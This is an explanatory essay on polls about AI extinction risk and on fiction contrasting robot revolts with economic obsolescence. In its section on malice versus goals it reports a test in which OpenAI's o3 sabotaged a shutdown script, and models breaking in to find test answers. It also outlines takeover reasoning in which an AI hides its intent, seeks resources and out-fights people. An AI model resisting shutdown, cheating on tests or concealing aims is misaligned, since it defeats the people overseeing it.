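People now connect AI with extinction more readily, but naming AI in this survey doesn't necessarily mean fearing it, because respondents have three blanks to fill and even someone who thinks extinction almost impossible can fill them. Overall opinion of AI worsened over part of the same period and then levelled off. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March 2026 that 55 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent a year earlier. A second Quinnipiac University poll with the same name, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*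 (2026), put the figure at 53 percent in late September, after a summer of news about rogue AI agents.

### What happens when the pollster names the threat

Far more people express concern about extinction when a pollster mentions it first. In April 2023, 12 percent of the Observatory's participants named AI unprompted, while more than three in five American adults told Morning Consult they were concerned that AI tools pose an existential threat to humans.

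A cleaner comparison comes from Britain, where two pollsters asked nearly the same question in different formats. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 adults to write in the three most likely causes of extinction in the next hundred years, and estimated that 9 percent of the British public would name AI. When YouGov had Britons choose up to three causes from a list in 2023, about 17 percent chose AI. Climate change and pandemics were less common answers with the list than in the open format, at 38 percent compared with 58 for climate change and 29 percent compared with 37 for pandemics. This is partly because people wrote in three causes but chose only about two from the list on average. That difference should have lowered AI's share too, yet it was nearly twice as high with the list.

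Elsey and Moss offer two explanations, both of which they call speculative. Some people may never have thought of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible once they see it on a list, in which case the list creates part of the opinion it measures. Others may have already believed this but kept quiet for fear of looking silly, until the list showed that it was an acceptable answer. The open format is biased in the other direction, because someone who writes down nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic has no room left for AI, however seriously they take it.

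The answers a poll offers also affect its results. On 16 and 17 September 2026, CNN and the polling firm SSRS asked 1,206 American adults about the possibility of AI one day surpassing human intelligence. 김 (2026) reported for a Korean news site, in *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려*, that 88 percent were concerned and 12 percent excited. The 88 percent is the largest figure in any of these polls for something close to the singularity, but the two shares add up to 100 percent, which left almost nobody in between.

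In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle answer, equally concerned and excited. CNN asked about the rapid growth of AI and found three-quarters more fearful than hopeful, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026). If Pew's middle group had had to choose and had split evenly, about 71 percent would have been more concerned. Most of the apparent disagreement between the two polls could therefore come from the lack of a middle option in CNN's question.

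CNN's 88 percent is also weak evidence of a considered view of superintelligence, because 87 percent were concerned about building more data centres. People who dislike AI seem to answer "concerned" to almost anything about it. Clearer Thinking, a site that publishes research on reasoning, studied 16 worries about AI and found that a single general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers. A high figure for one fear may largely reflect that general concern.

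In Politico's poll of more than 2,000 adults, also from September, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Seventeen percent were almost certain of it, and 22 percent thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives the exact share in its headline but describes it as fear. Those respondents may well be afraid, but the figure measures how likely they think the disaster is.

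The strength of the wording explains much of the remaining difference between polls. The lowest prompted figure from 2026 is in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, which reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent called extinction from AI likely. The highest is Quinnipiac University's 73 percent, which combines the 38 percent who were "very" concerned about something that could "potentially" happen with those who were "somewhat" concerned.

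| American poll, 2026 | What the figure counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jain, May–June | Say extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, August | Name AI, unprompted, among three possible causes of extinction | 34% |
| YouGov, February–March | Are concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Politico, September | See at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
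| Quinnipiac University, September | Are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Timing accounts for some of the spread, since the two highest figures come from September, when a researcher had just left Anthropic with a public warning and Amodei had called for a slowdown. But there is no reason to expect the figures to agree, and any one of them alone gives a very partial picture. Even people who give a number disagree widely. In an earlier American survey that Elsey and Moss cite, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15 percent, while the most common answer was about 1 percent.

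### Outside the United States

Australians also became more worried, though from a lower base. In October 2025, one in four saw a risk that AI would cause human extinction within twenty years, up from one in five in 2023, according to Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025). The twenty-year limit probably lowers the figure compared with the American polls. The share of Australians who thought AI's risks to society outweigh its benefits rose from 52 percent in 2024 to 64 percent in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026).

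King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in Britain in April and found that 41 percent were afraid of AI, while 24 percent thought it was positive for humanity. Nearly half would rather avoid AI-based technologies. In the Observatory's early work, 11 percent of a Dutch sample named AI as a cause of extinction, compared with 7 percent of an American sample.

These are all rich Western countries. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the polling in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than Americans or Britons, and that surveys rarely cover the poorer parts of the world. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in 2019, including Brazil, India and Nigeria, but they used online panels that overrepresent city-dwellers in poorer countries. They also warn that members of Indian panels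 are unusually prone to give the answers they think a researcher wants, which may explain some of the optimism recorded in India.

Western opinion was also more optimistic in the past. A 2018 Gallup poll cited by Kelley and colleagues found that 76 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives. In Quinnipiac's 2026 polls, only 34 percent expected more good than harm. The questions were worded differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

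### Lost jobs or a machine uprising?

"Scary Robots" remains the most direct comparison of the two storylines, because Cave and colleagues put both to the same people in the same format. They surveyed 1,078 British adults and asked those who had heard of AI about eight common narratives. People rated their feelings and expectations on scales of 1 to 10, and the figures below count only scores of 1 to 3 or 8 to 10.

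| | Obsolescence | Uprising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had heard of it in the media or in conversation | 55% | 44% |
| Concerned | 51% | 45% |
| Excited | 8% | 7% |
| Thought it likely to come true | 35% | 30% |
| Thought it unlikely to come true | 12% | 16% |
| Expected it to affect them in their lifetime (range across age groups) | 33–40% | 20–23% |

Obsolescence scored slightly higher than being overpowered by machines on recognition, concern and likelihood. The largest gap was in what people expected to experience themselves, with far more expecting machines to replace them within their lifetime than to overpower them. As explained earlier, both statements were broader than the stories they represented, which may have raised their scores.

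Men had heard of the uprising more often than women (48 percent versus 39 percent), and richer and better-educated groups more often than others (47 percent versus 39 percent). The second difference surprised the researchers because British tabloids often illustrate AI news with pictures of the Terminator. About 62 percent of respondents, including one who wrote "Who is going to ask me?", felt unable to influence how AI develops.

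Recent pollsters tend to ask people what they expect AI to do to jobs, but how worried they are about human survival. In March 2026, 70 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent in April 2025, and only 7 percent expected more jobs. In May, CBS News (2026) found 65 percent expecting fewer jobs and 18 percent expecting more. Because the questions differ, comparing these figures with the 73 percent concerned about human survival doesn't show that Americans take the two dangers about equally seriously.

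When only forecasts are compared, however, many more people expect obsolescence, at least in the narrow sense of lost jobs, than extinction. In the spring of 2026, between 65 and 70 percent expected AI to cut jobs, whereas 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely in the poll that Jain reported.

More people expect AI to cause job losses than extinction, but concern about extinction can be more common than concern about losing one's own job. Only 30 percent of employed Americans were concerned in March that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21 percent a year before. One of the Quinnipiac researchers remarked that people seem readier to predict a bad labour market than to imagine losing their own place in it. Dreksler and colleagues had similarly found that people across North America and Europe expected AI to raise unemployment, but most did not expect it to take their own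 job in the next few years. Extinction would affect everyone, which may be one reason why so many people report concern about it even though comparatively few call it likely.

The job figures also cover only part of the obsolescence story. A person could expect AI to destroy jobs and still expect new ones to appear later, or expect governments to share out the proceeds. King's College London came a little closer to the full story when it found that most people in Britain worry that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates (Desmarais, 2026, *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*). That finding still does not cover the loss of purpose or influence that fuller versions of the story describe.

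Concern about extinction is an equally imperfect measure of fear of a robot revolt, since machines could cause extinction without rebelling, and people could cause it by using machines as weapons. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac University asked Americans which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents.

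Concern about extinction may also be becoming more partisan than concern about jobs. Concern about jobs crosses party lines, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which describes an October poll where eight in ten also wanted AI kept under human control. Concern about extinction did too in 2023, when 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, those shares were 61 percent and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Politico's poll found a smaller gap, with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

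How much people say AI matters to them also depends on the question format. In a September CNN poll, 64 percent of registered voters said that AI and data centres would be a very important factor in the midterm elections. In the earlier poll that Jain reported, voters had to pick their top two issues, and only 6 percent included AI. Among the 27 percent who thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, fewer than one in ten chose it.

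## Where does the robot revolt story come from, and how does it work?

Samuel Butler wrote one of the earliest detailed accounts of machines supplanting people, and in his version the people start the war. Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it appeared and wondered what would happen if machines evolved too. He gave his answer in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed in June 1863. He argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them best, which does for machines what natural selection does for animals. In time machines would surpass people in power and self-control, and people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us.

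Butler's machines have "no evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice". He expected them to treat people kindly, because they would need human hands to feed, repair and build them. He still called on people to destroy every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". The passage that alarmed Joy in 2000, about machines that nobody can risk switching off, makes much the same argument.

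Butler expanded the letter into three chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator reaches a remote country where the authorities jail him after finding a watch in his pocket. Centuries earlier, a professor had convinced the inhabitants that machines would supplant them. They destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years, and the civil war over this decision is said to have halved the population. The professor's treatise opens with the idea that machines might become conscious, although KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, says Butler barely touched on it. The professor argues that people should take no comfort from machines having little consciousness now, because a mollusc does not have much either. Turing cited the novel in 1951, when he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

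### R.U.R.: unemployment first, revolt second

The Czech writer Karel Čapek added the revolt. He wrote his play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* in 1920, and it opened in Prague early in 1921 and in New York in 1922, according to Jerz's online guide of the same name (1999). The play also introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning drudgery or servitude. Čapek told readers of the newspaper Lidové noviny (1933) that he had considered calling his artificial workers "Labori" but found the name bookish, and that his brother Josef suggested "Robots" instead. Čapek's Robots look like people and are made of flesh rather than metal. A factory mixes the flesh in troughs and spins their nerves in a mill.

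The English version of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923) opens at a thriving Robot business on an island. Old Rossum, the inventor, had wanted to build a man to prove that God was unnecessary. A younger Rossum, an engineer, left out whatever does not help with work, such as feeling happy or playing the piano. A Robot costs $150, replaces two and a half workmen, and runs for three-quarters of a cent an hour, food included. Busman, the business manager, says that any factory that doesn't buy Robots will go out of business. The general manager, Domin, accepts that all workers will lose their jobs, but he expects goods to be practically free within ten years, so that people can live only to perfect themselves. Alquist, the company's builder, objects that there was some virtue in toil. Helena Glory, a visitor who later marries Domin, has come to liberate the Robots but learns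 that they have no use for wages and no wish for freedom.

The second act takes place ten years later, and the audience hears what has happened in between. Workmen in America rioted and smashed Robots, so people armed the Robots against the rioters. Governments then used Robots as soldiers in many wars. In one occupied territory, Robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians, evidently on their commander's orders. Women have stopped having children, and Dr Gall, the head of research, says that with so many Robots about, people are becoming superfluous. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, manufacturers keep ordering Robots, and governments want bigger armies. Gall says nobody dares to demand a complete halt because people find it convenient to have Robots do their work.

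All of this happens before the Robots make any demand, and short summaries of the play often leave it out. The uprising takes up roughly the second half of the play. Helena burns the instructions for making Robots, hoping that the factory will close. The same morning, the mail boat arrives on time, carrying only leaflets. The Robots have formed an organisation, seized the weapons, telegraphs, railways and ships, and ordered one another to kill every human being and then go back to work. They outnumber people by at least a thousand to one.

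The managers electrify the garden fence and agree to trade the instructions for making Robots for their own lives, but Helena has burnt the instructions. Busman runs out with half a billion in banknotes and cheques to buy the Robots off, and dies on the fence. When the Robots capture the power station, they kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. A year later, they have dug up a billion tons of coal that nobody needs. Eight million Robots have died, the rest cannot make more, and Alquist cannot rediscover the formula. At the end of the play, two Robots who have fallen in love each offer to die for the other, and Alquist sends them away as a new Adam and Eve.

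While they wait for the attack, the managers argue about the cause. Gall confesses that he secretly made a few hundred Robots more irritable and more human. Helena had asked him to, hoping that they would then stop hating people. Busman calculates that this is about one Robot in a million, which he thinks is too few to matter. He blames the number of Robots, which he says was controlled by demand and never by the company. Both men may be right, because Gall's changes produced leaders such as the Robot Radius, and the market and the wars had already supplied armed Robots to follow them.

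### A revolt of slaves or of workers?

The scholarly essay *Enslaved Minds* compares the play, the film *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels with the history of slave revolts. Much of the play's dialogue supports this reading. The company buys and sells Robots, the managers laugh at the idea of paying them, and Helena talks like an abolitionist.

Other details suggest a workers' revolution. Čapek wrote the play three years after the Bolsheviks took power in Russia, and the Robots' manifesto appeals to Robots throughout the world. The English translation strengthened this impression. *The Phenomenology of Robots* (Kinyon, 1999) quotes the Czech text, in which the manifesto comes from the first "racial" organisation of Robots. The 1923 English version uses "International" instead, the socialists' name for their federations of workers' parties. The translator, Paul Selver, also cut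 a second Robot leader, Damon, who offers himself for dissection for the good of the others, and gave some of Damon's lines to Radius.

Radius fits neither reading well, because mistreatment does not explain what he wants. Helena has put him in charge of the library and hopes he will prove that Robots are people's equals, but he tells her he wants to be master over people. Kinyon interprets this through the philosopher Hegel, who argued that a master needs someone else to recognise him as master. A slave who kills all the masters therefore gains nothing, and the Robots end up owning a world they have no use for. When Alquist asks why they destroyed mankind, Radius tells him to read history and says that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who wants to be human.

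The Robots rebel largely because they have become like us, so the play's value as a forecast depends on whether machines would acquire human ambitions. Čapek may not have intended a forecast. He thought critics paid too much attention to the Robots, and Jerz quotes him as being "much more interested in men".

### Asimov and the Frankenstein complex

By the late 1930s, magazines had printed so many stories of robots destroying their makers that the American writer Isaac Asimov was tired of them. He called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex", meaning the expectation that any artificial being will turn on its creator. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein refuses to give his creature a mate because he fears "a race of devils" that might threaten mankind. Asimov thought a competent engineer would do better. People put hilts on knives and insulation on wires,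 and he expected them to build safety into robots in the same way. He first stated his Three Laws of Robotics in full in the story "Runaround" (1942):

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless this conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

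Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics rule out the usual revolt because they rank self-preservation last, so a robot must switch itself off if someone tells it to. But the First Law, which forbids robots from harming people or letting them come to harm, outranks orders. A robot that believed its shutdown would lead to harm would therefore have to resist. Asimov used this loophole in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which the machines that run the world economy quietly remove their opponents from influential jobs because they reason that people would suffer without the machines.

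Most of his robot stories are about such faults. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury casually tell an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a pool. The pool is dangerous, and the designers have given this model an unusually strong Third Law to protect their investment. The robot ends up circling at the distance where the weak order and the strong instinct for safety cancel out, until one of the men walks into danger and the First Law takes over. This is much closer to an engineering problem than to a rebellion. As a safety method, though, the laws would need a definition of "harm" that a machine could apply reliably, and Asimov never supplied one. (The 2004 film *I, Robot* used his title and laws for the kind of uprising he had been trying to avoid.)

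### From HAL to the Matrix

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter and has to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts who are awake. After HAL reports a fault that doesn't exist, the astronauts go into a pod where he can't hear them and discuss disconnecting him, but he reads their lips. He kills one of them and three sleeping colleagues, and locks the other astronaut outside. The survivor gets back in and removes HAL's memory piece by piece.

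In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government seals a computer called Colossus inside a mountain and gives it control of the country's nuclear missiles, so that no human error can start a war. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the humans restore the connection. Engineers then secretly try to disarm the warheads, and Colossus detonates two warheads in their silos. It offers people a choice between peace under its rule and death, and it is still in charge when the film ends.

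In *WarGames* (1983), the Air Force replaces its missile crews with a computer because too many of them hesitated in a drill. A teenager who thinks he has broken into a games company asks the computer for a game of global thermonuclear war. The computer sets out to win and starts searching for the real launch codes. It stops only after it plays noughts and crosses against itself, simulates every possible nuclear war, and learns from this that nobody can win. The film also influenced American policy on computer security.

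*The Terminator* (1984) and its first sequel (1991) are about Skynet, a defence network that runs without human input. In the sequel's account, Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fires missiles at Russia so that the Russian reply will kill its enemies at home. Three billion people die. Machines hunt the survivors for decades, but a human army defeats them by 2029. As a last resort, Skynet sends a killer back in time to murder the human leader's mother.

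In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won. They grow people in pods for power and occupy their minds with a simulated world, while a small resistance fights from an underground city. *The Second Renaissance* (2003), an animated prequel, explains how the war began. A household robot kills the owner who wants to scrap it, and people drive the machines out. The exiled machines establish a country whose goods are so cheap that human economies fail, and human governments respond by attacking it. This is the closest of these screen stories to *R.U.R.*, because economic ruin comes before the war in both.

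### The four steps of the plot

The typical revolt has four steps, and each rests on an assumption that at least one of these storytellers managed without.

| Step | Assumption | A story without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines gain minds | Self-awareness arrives at a definite moment and brings new wishes | *WarGames*: the computer never does anything but play to win |
| They form a grievance or fear being switched off | Machines value freedom or survival for their own sake, as people do | *Colossus*: the computer is carrying out its order to prevent war |
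| They strike openly | Fighting now beats waiting, and all the machines take the same side | "The Evitable Conflict": the machines take control without anyone noticing |
| A human resistance can win | The two sides are closely enough matched for the war to last | *R.U.R.*: the island falls within a day |

Skynet changes from a tool into an enemy when it becomes self-aware. The physicist David Deutsch expects a general AI to be self-aware because it will be able to think about anything, including itself. That kind of self-awareness gives it no reason to turn against people. A machine needs a goal and the ability to plan before it can be dangerous, and a chess program has both even though, as far as anyone knows, it isn't conscious.

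The fear of death is harder to dismiss, because a machine's makers can have a practical reason to build in self-preservation. Animals fear death because those that didn't left fewer offspring, and a designed machine has no such ancestry. Most of Čapek's Robots walk into the stamping mill without complaint. But in the first act, years before the revolt, Gall is already developing pain nerves for them, because Robots that feel no pain keep breaking their fingers in the machinery. The company wants the Robots to avoid damage because they are its property.

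Domin's last scheme is to prevent solidarity among the robots by building "National Robots" of different colours and languages, which people could teach to hate one another. The plan is ugly, but it exposes a weakness in the plot, because nothing guarantees that machines built by rival companies or armies would unite against people.

### Malice or a goal?

In September 2026, *Cineplexity*, a film segment on American public radio, suggested that Hollywood had seen the AI apocalypse coming and that its killer-AI films "feel more real than ever" (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026). Researchers who worry about an AI takeover mostly fear that AI would be indifferent to people, rather than malicious as it is in these films.

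Their argument applies to any capable system that plans ahead to achieve a goal. The system is usually more likely to succeed if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. More money, computing power and influence would help with almost any goal, so it has a reason to acquire them. People might stop it or change its goal, so they are an obstacle whether or not it is hostile to them. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared this to engineers building a hydroelectric dam, who don't hate ants but will flood an anthill that is in the way.

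Eden cites the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that self-preservation may be a basic drive in AI systems, and Bostrom, who argued that it could emerge in a superintelligence without anyone programming it. Eden also notes that Omohundro's case depends on several assumptions. One is presumably that the system's goals extend far enough into the future for a shutdown to interfere with them. A system that only completes short tasks, or that gives high priority to accepting correction, might have no reason to resist shutdown.

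By this standard, the films of 1968 to 1983 do better than the more famous ones that followed. HAL protects the mission, Colossus prevents war, and the *WarGames* computer plays to win. Eden likewise considers HAL a subtler and more rational AI than Skynet. *The Matrix* does worst because its machines use people as batteries. A human body gives off less energy than its food contained, so the machines would get more by burning the food.

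The films' most accurate prediction is that AI would resist shutdown. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that a script would soon shut them down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Palisade suspected that training had rewarded the model for getting around obstacles, which would fit the researchers' argument better than a fear of death would. The break-in at Hugging Face a year later can also be explained without a grievance, since the models were looking for answers to a test.

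The films are also right that people might choose to give machines control of weapons. Their characters' reasons are plausible. Colossus's makers want to remove human error, and the civilian engineer who proposes the change in *WarGames* wants to remove human hesitation. Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, because a person would be too slow. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Real delegation is likely to be more gradual than in the films, though, with many systems each taking over a small part of the work.

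The long war is mostly drama. Skynet's lasts more than thirty years, which would require two very evenly matched sides. A simple model of battle by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, from the time of the First World War, shows why. Let *H* be the number of human fighters and *M* the number of machines. If each machine kills *m* people per unit of time and each person destroys *h* machines, then

d*H*/d*t* = −*mM* and d*M*/d*t* = −*hH*.

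So *mM*² − *hH*² stays constant throughout the battle. If the sides start with equal numbers and each machine is *k* times as effective as each person (so *m* = *kh*), the share of machines left at the end is √(1 − 1/*k*). The battle lasts artanh(1/√*k*)/(*h*√*k*), which is close to 1/(*hk*) when *k* is large. The table uses the value of *h* for which a war against machines twice as effective as people lasts five years.

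| Effectiveness of each machine (person = 1) | Machines surviving | Length of the war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 30% | 14 years |
| 2 | 71% | 5 years |
| 10 | 95% | 10 months |
| 100 | 99.5% | 1 month |

Even this probably overstates the humans' chances, because it assumes that the machines would fight an open battle. A far more capable opponent could use an engineered disease, for example, instead of humanoid soldiers with guns. It would also have little reason to reveal itself before it was sure of winning. A long struggle is more plausible if an AI only about as capable as people attacks too early, or if other AI systems fight on the human side.

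The oldest stories are more careful than the films about how much machines depend on people. Butler's machines need people to build and repair them, and Čapek's Robots are dying out because they killed everyone who knew how to make more. Present AI systems also depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews that people run. An AI that understood this would have good reason to keep cooperating until machines could do all of that work.

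## How does fiction about economically unnecessary people differ from the robot revolt?

In fiction about economically unnecessary people, the machines mostly do what people built them to do, but people still lose something. *R.U.R.* combined this story with the revolt, since its Robots make workers unnecessary years before they attack. Other writers left out the war and disagreed about what people would lose. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks thought it might be very little.

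### Skill and purpose

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined people who can no longer look after themselves. Each lives alone in a small underground room, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, medicine and something like video calls. Vashti spends her days giving and hearing lectures. Her son Kuno climbs to the surface without permission, and the Machine's repair apparatus drags him back. The authorities then abolish the respirators that people need outdoors. Forster writes that people's minds "had been prepared beforehand", because advanced thinkers already considered trips to the surface vulgar (HiLobrow online edition, chapter 3).

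By then nobody understands the Machine beyond their own small duty. When the air turns foul and the light fades, people complain, fail to fix anything and get used to it. A lecturer asks, "What matter so long as the Machine goes on?" Then it stops, and almost everyone underground dies. MIT Technology Review's *Fiction That Gets AI Right* (2017) compares this world with Kurzweil's singularity, except that here it is the last step before the end. The plot works without an intelligent Machine because the disaster comes from what people have forgotten.

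In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), people keep their skills but are not allowed to use them. Underhill sells household robots, and his business fails when new robots called humanoids arrive and offer a better service. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They apply the last part so strictly that they forbid driving, sharp tools and most sports, and they fit doors that only a humanoid can open. They drug people who remain unhappy or operate on their brains. Their inventor, who built them to save people from war, tries to shut them down and fails. He wakes from surgery contented, with no memory of having made them, and Underhill goes home knowing he has to look happy.

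Asimov's First Law contains almost the same instruction, and Williamson showed how badly it could turn out. His humanoids have no malice toward people, but they use force, which makes the story close to a robot revolt.

In Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), machines make people economically unnecessary without using force. Vonnegut had worked in public relations for General Electric, and he set the book in Ilium, a factory town in New York State. Engineers have recorded the best machinist's movements on tape, and the tape now runs the lathes. Machines also use test scores to decide who may have a career. Everyone else gets a house, appliances and insurance, and must choose between the army and a road-mending corps nicknamed the Reeks and Wrecks. One engineer soon loses his job because he invents a device that can do it.

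These people are fairly comfortable, but they feel useless. Paul Proteus, who manages the Ilium works, joins a rebellion that smashes the machines. Before the rebels surrender, some of them are happily repairing a drinks machine that dispenses something nobody likes. Vonnegut's ending is bleak about the rebellion but perceptive about work, because people wreck the machines out of a wish to be useful and start rebuilding them for the same reason.

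### Plenty, income and ownership

In Frederik Pohl's comedy "The Midas Plague" (1954), robots make so many goods that the government gives each household a quota to use up. The poor live in enormous houses and have to eat, drink and wear out more than they can bear, while the rich have small homes and may work more often. Morey Fry, who has married above his class, secretly orders his own robots to wear out his quota of clothes and equipment. Officials discover this and promote him, and robots become the country's consumers.

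The premise is doubtful economics, because manufacturers could make less. But in his solution, Pohl noticed that machines could replace people as customers as well as workers, a possibility that most stories of obsolescence skip.

Pohl extended the idea in *Midas World* (1983), a collection of linked stories. Graham, in *Work in the Future*, quotes a passage in which forecasters, economists and politicians all expect displaced workers to attack the robots, but "it didn't happen." In "Servant of the People", Congressman O'Hare runs for re-election against a robot mayor in a lawful, peaceful contest. The robot praises him for having sponsored equal rights for robots and promises that if people give up the chore of choosing their leaders, "human life can be pure pleasure!" O'Hare is sure that voters want a human touch, and fails to notice how many voters are now robots.

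Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, was more interested in income and freedom. His novella *Manna* (2003) begins in a fast-food restaurant, where new software replaces the manager but not the cooks. The software speaks to each worker through a headset and dictates every step. Restaurant owners love it, and other industries adopt it. The systems share their records, so a worker with a bad record in one can't find a job anywhere. Robots that can see eventually take the remaining jobs. The government moves the unemployed into cheap dormitories, where robots feed them and keep them from leaving.

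The narrator escapes to Australia, where a community with equally good robots gives every member a share of the output. Brain attributes the difference between the two societies to ownership. His utopia also has a drawback, because its members accept implants that let robotic referees stop anyone who is about to hurt somebody.

In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), people lose their place in the economy altogether. The novel follows three generations of one family through a singularity. Automated companies and altered minds develop a system of exchange, Economics 2.0, that is too fast and complicated for ordinary people to use. Anyone who wants to take part has to change their own mind until little of it is human. The new minds dismantle the inner planets to build computers, and the remaining people retreat to the outer solar system and later flee it. The new minds want the matter, and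 people have nothing to offer that would outbid them. People are displaced without a war, much like the ants in Hawking's flooded anthill, but through a market instead of an engineering project.

### Comfort without agency

Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) shows people who have every comfort and make no decisions. The passengers of the spaceship *Axiom* are descended from people who left an Earth buried in rubbish 700 years ago. They ride in floating chairs, look at screens and drink their meals, and they have grown too fat and weak to walk easily. Robots do all the work. When a living plant shows that people could go home, the captain wants to turn back, but the autopilot refuses because of a secret order given centuries earlier by the head of the company that built the ship. The captain struggles to his feet and switches the autopilot off.

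The film needed a machine villain for its climax, and even this villain is following a human order. The passengers' decline didn't require a villain. The film is also unusually hopeful about how fast people would recover, since the passengers start farming as soon as they land, after many generations without practice.

Banks's Culture novels, beginning with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), are fiction's main argument that being unnecessary can be good. Artificial Minds, far more intelligent than any person, run the ships and huge space habitats of a civilisation without money. Its people live for centuries in good health, change sex or body as they like, work only if it amuses them, and may leave whenever they want. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer asks a Mind whether it could write a symphony in his style, and it admits that it could. When he asks what the point of composing is, the Mind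 compares him to a climber who struggles for days to reach a summit and finds picnickers who came by aircraft, though most climbers still think the climb worth making.

This is a good answer to Vonnegut. People still play chess although computers beat them, and few amateur musicians give up because professionals exist. It is less convincing about agency. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture's agents manoeuvre a bored champion into a contest that brings down a foreign empire, and he learns much later how thoroughly they used him. He has a better life than almost anyone in history, but it depends on the Minds staying kind. Banks made them kind, but researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that with real systems, and the Culture's appeal as a goal is not evidence that we can reach it.

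### The storylines compared

| | Robot revolt | Economic obsolescence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Machines turn on people | Employers, customers and governments prefer machines |
| Motive | Hatred, fear of shutdown, or a mission that people obstruct | Profit, convenience, safety or competition; the machines need no motive |
| Speed | Hours to decades | Years to centuries |
| Legality | Open violence against the law | Mostly lawful purchases, dismissals and elections |
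| Who gains | The machines, if they win | Owners and, for a time, customers |
| Who is to blame | A machine, its maker or whoever armed it | Hardly anyone, since each decision looks reasonable |
| Suggested remedy | An off switch, better safeguards or armed resistance | Shared ownership, a guaranteed income, limits on machines, or a new idea of purpose |
| Usual ending | Victory, defeat or extinction | A way of life that nobody chose, or slow collapse |

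Of these differences, blame probably matters most to how people react. Viewers of *The Terminator* know whom to fight, but *The Machine Stops* has no culprit, and even Brain's restaurant owners would go out of business if they refused software that their competitors had bought. Risk researchers make a similar distinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents, with no single defining event. Its flowchart runs from widespread use of AI to lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive.

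The remedies differ too. Making machines perfectly obedient could prevent every revolt, but a society could still end up like Ilium because obedient machines can put their owners' staff out of work.

Writers can blur the line between the two kinds of story by adding a villain. *Thinking machines won't need us* gives *Elysium* (2013) as an example of the Hollywood version of obsolescence. In the film, the rich live in orbit above a ruined Earth, so the audience has somebody to hate. The Irish Times suggests that film-makers do this because, although death by robot is everywhere in fiction, losing a job in middle age to a program that makes mediocre pictures is too ordinary and depressing to interest them.

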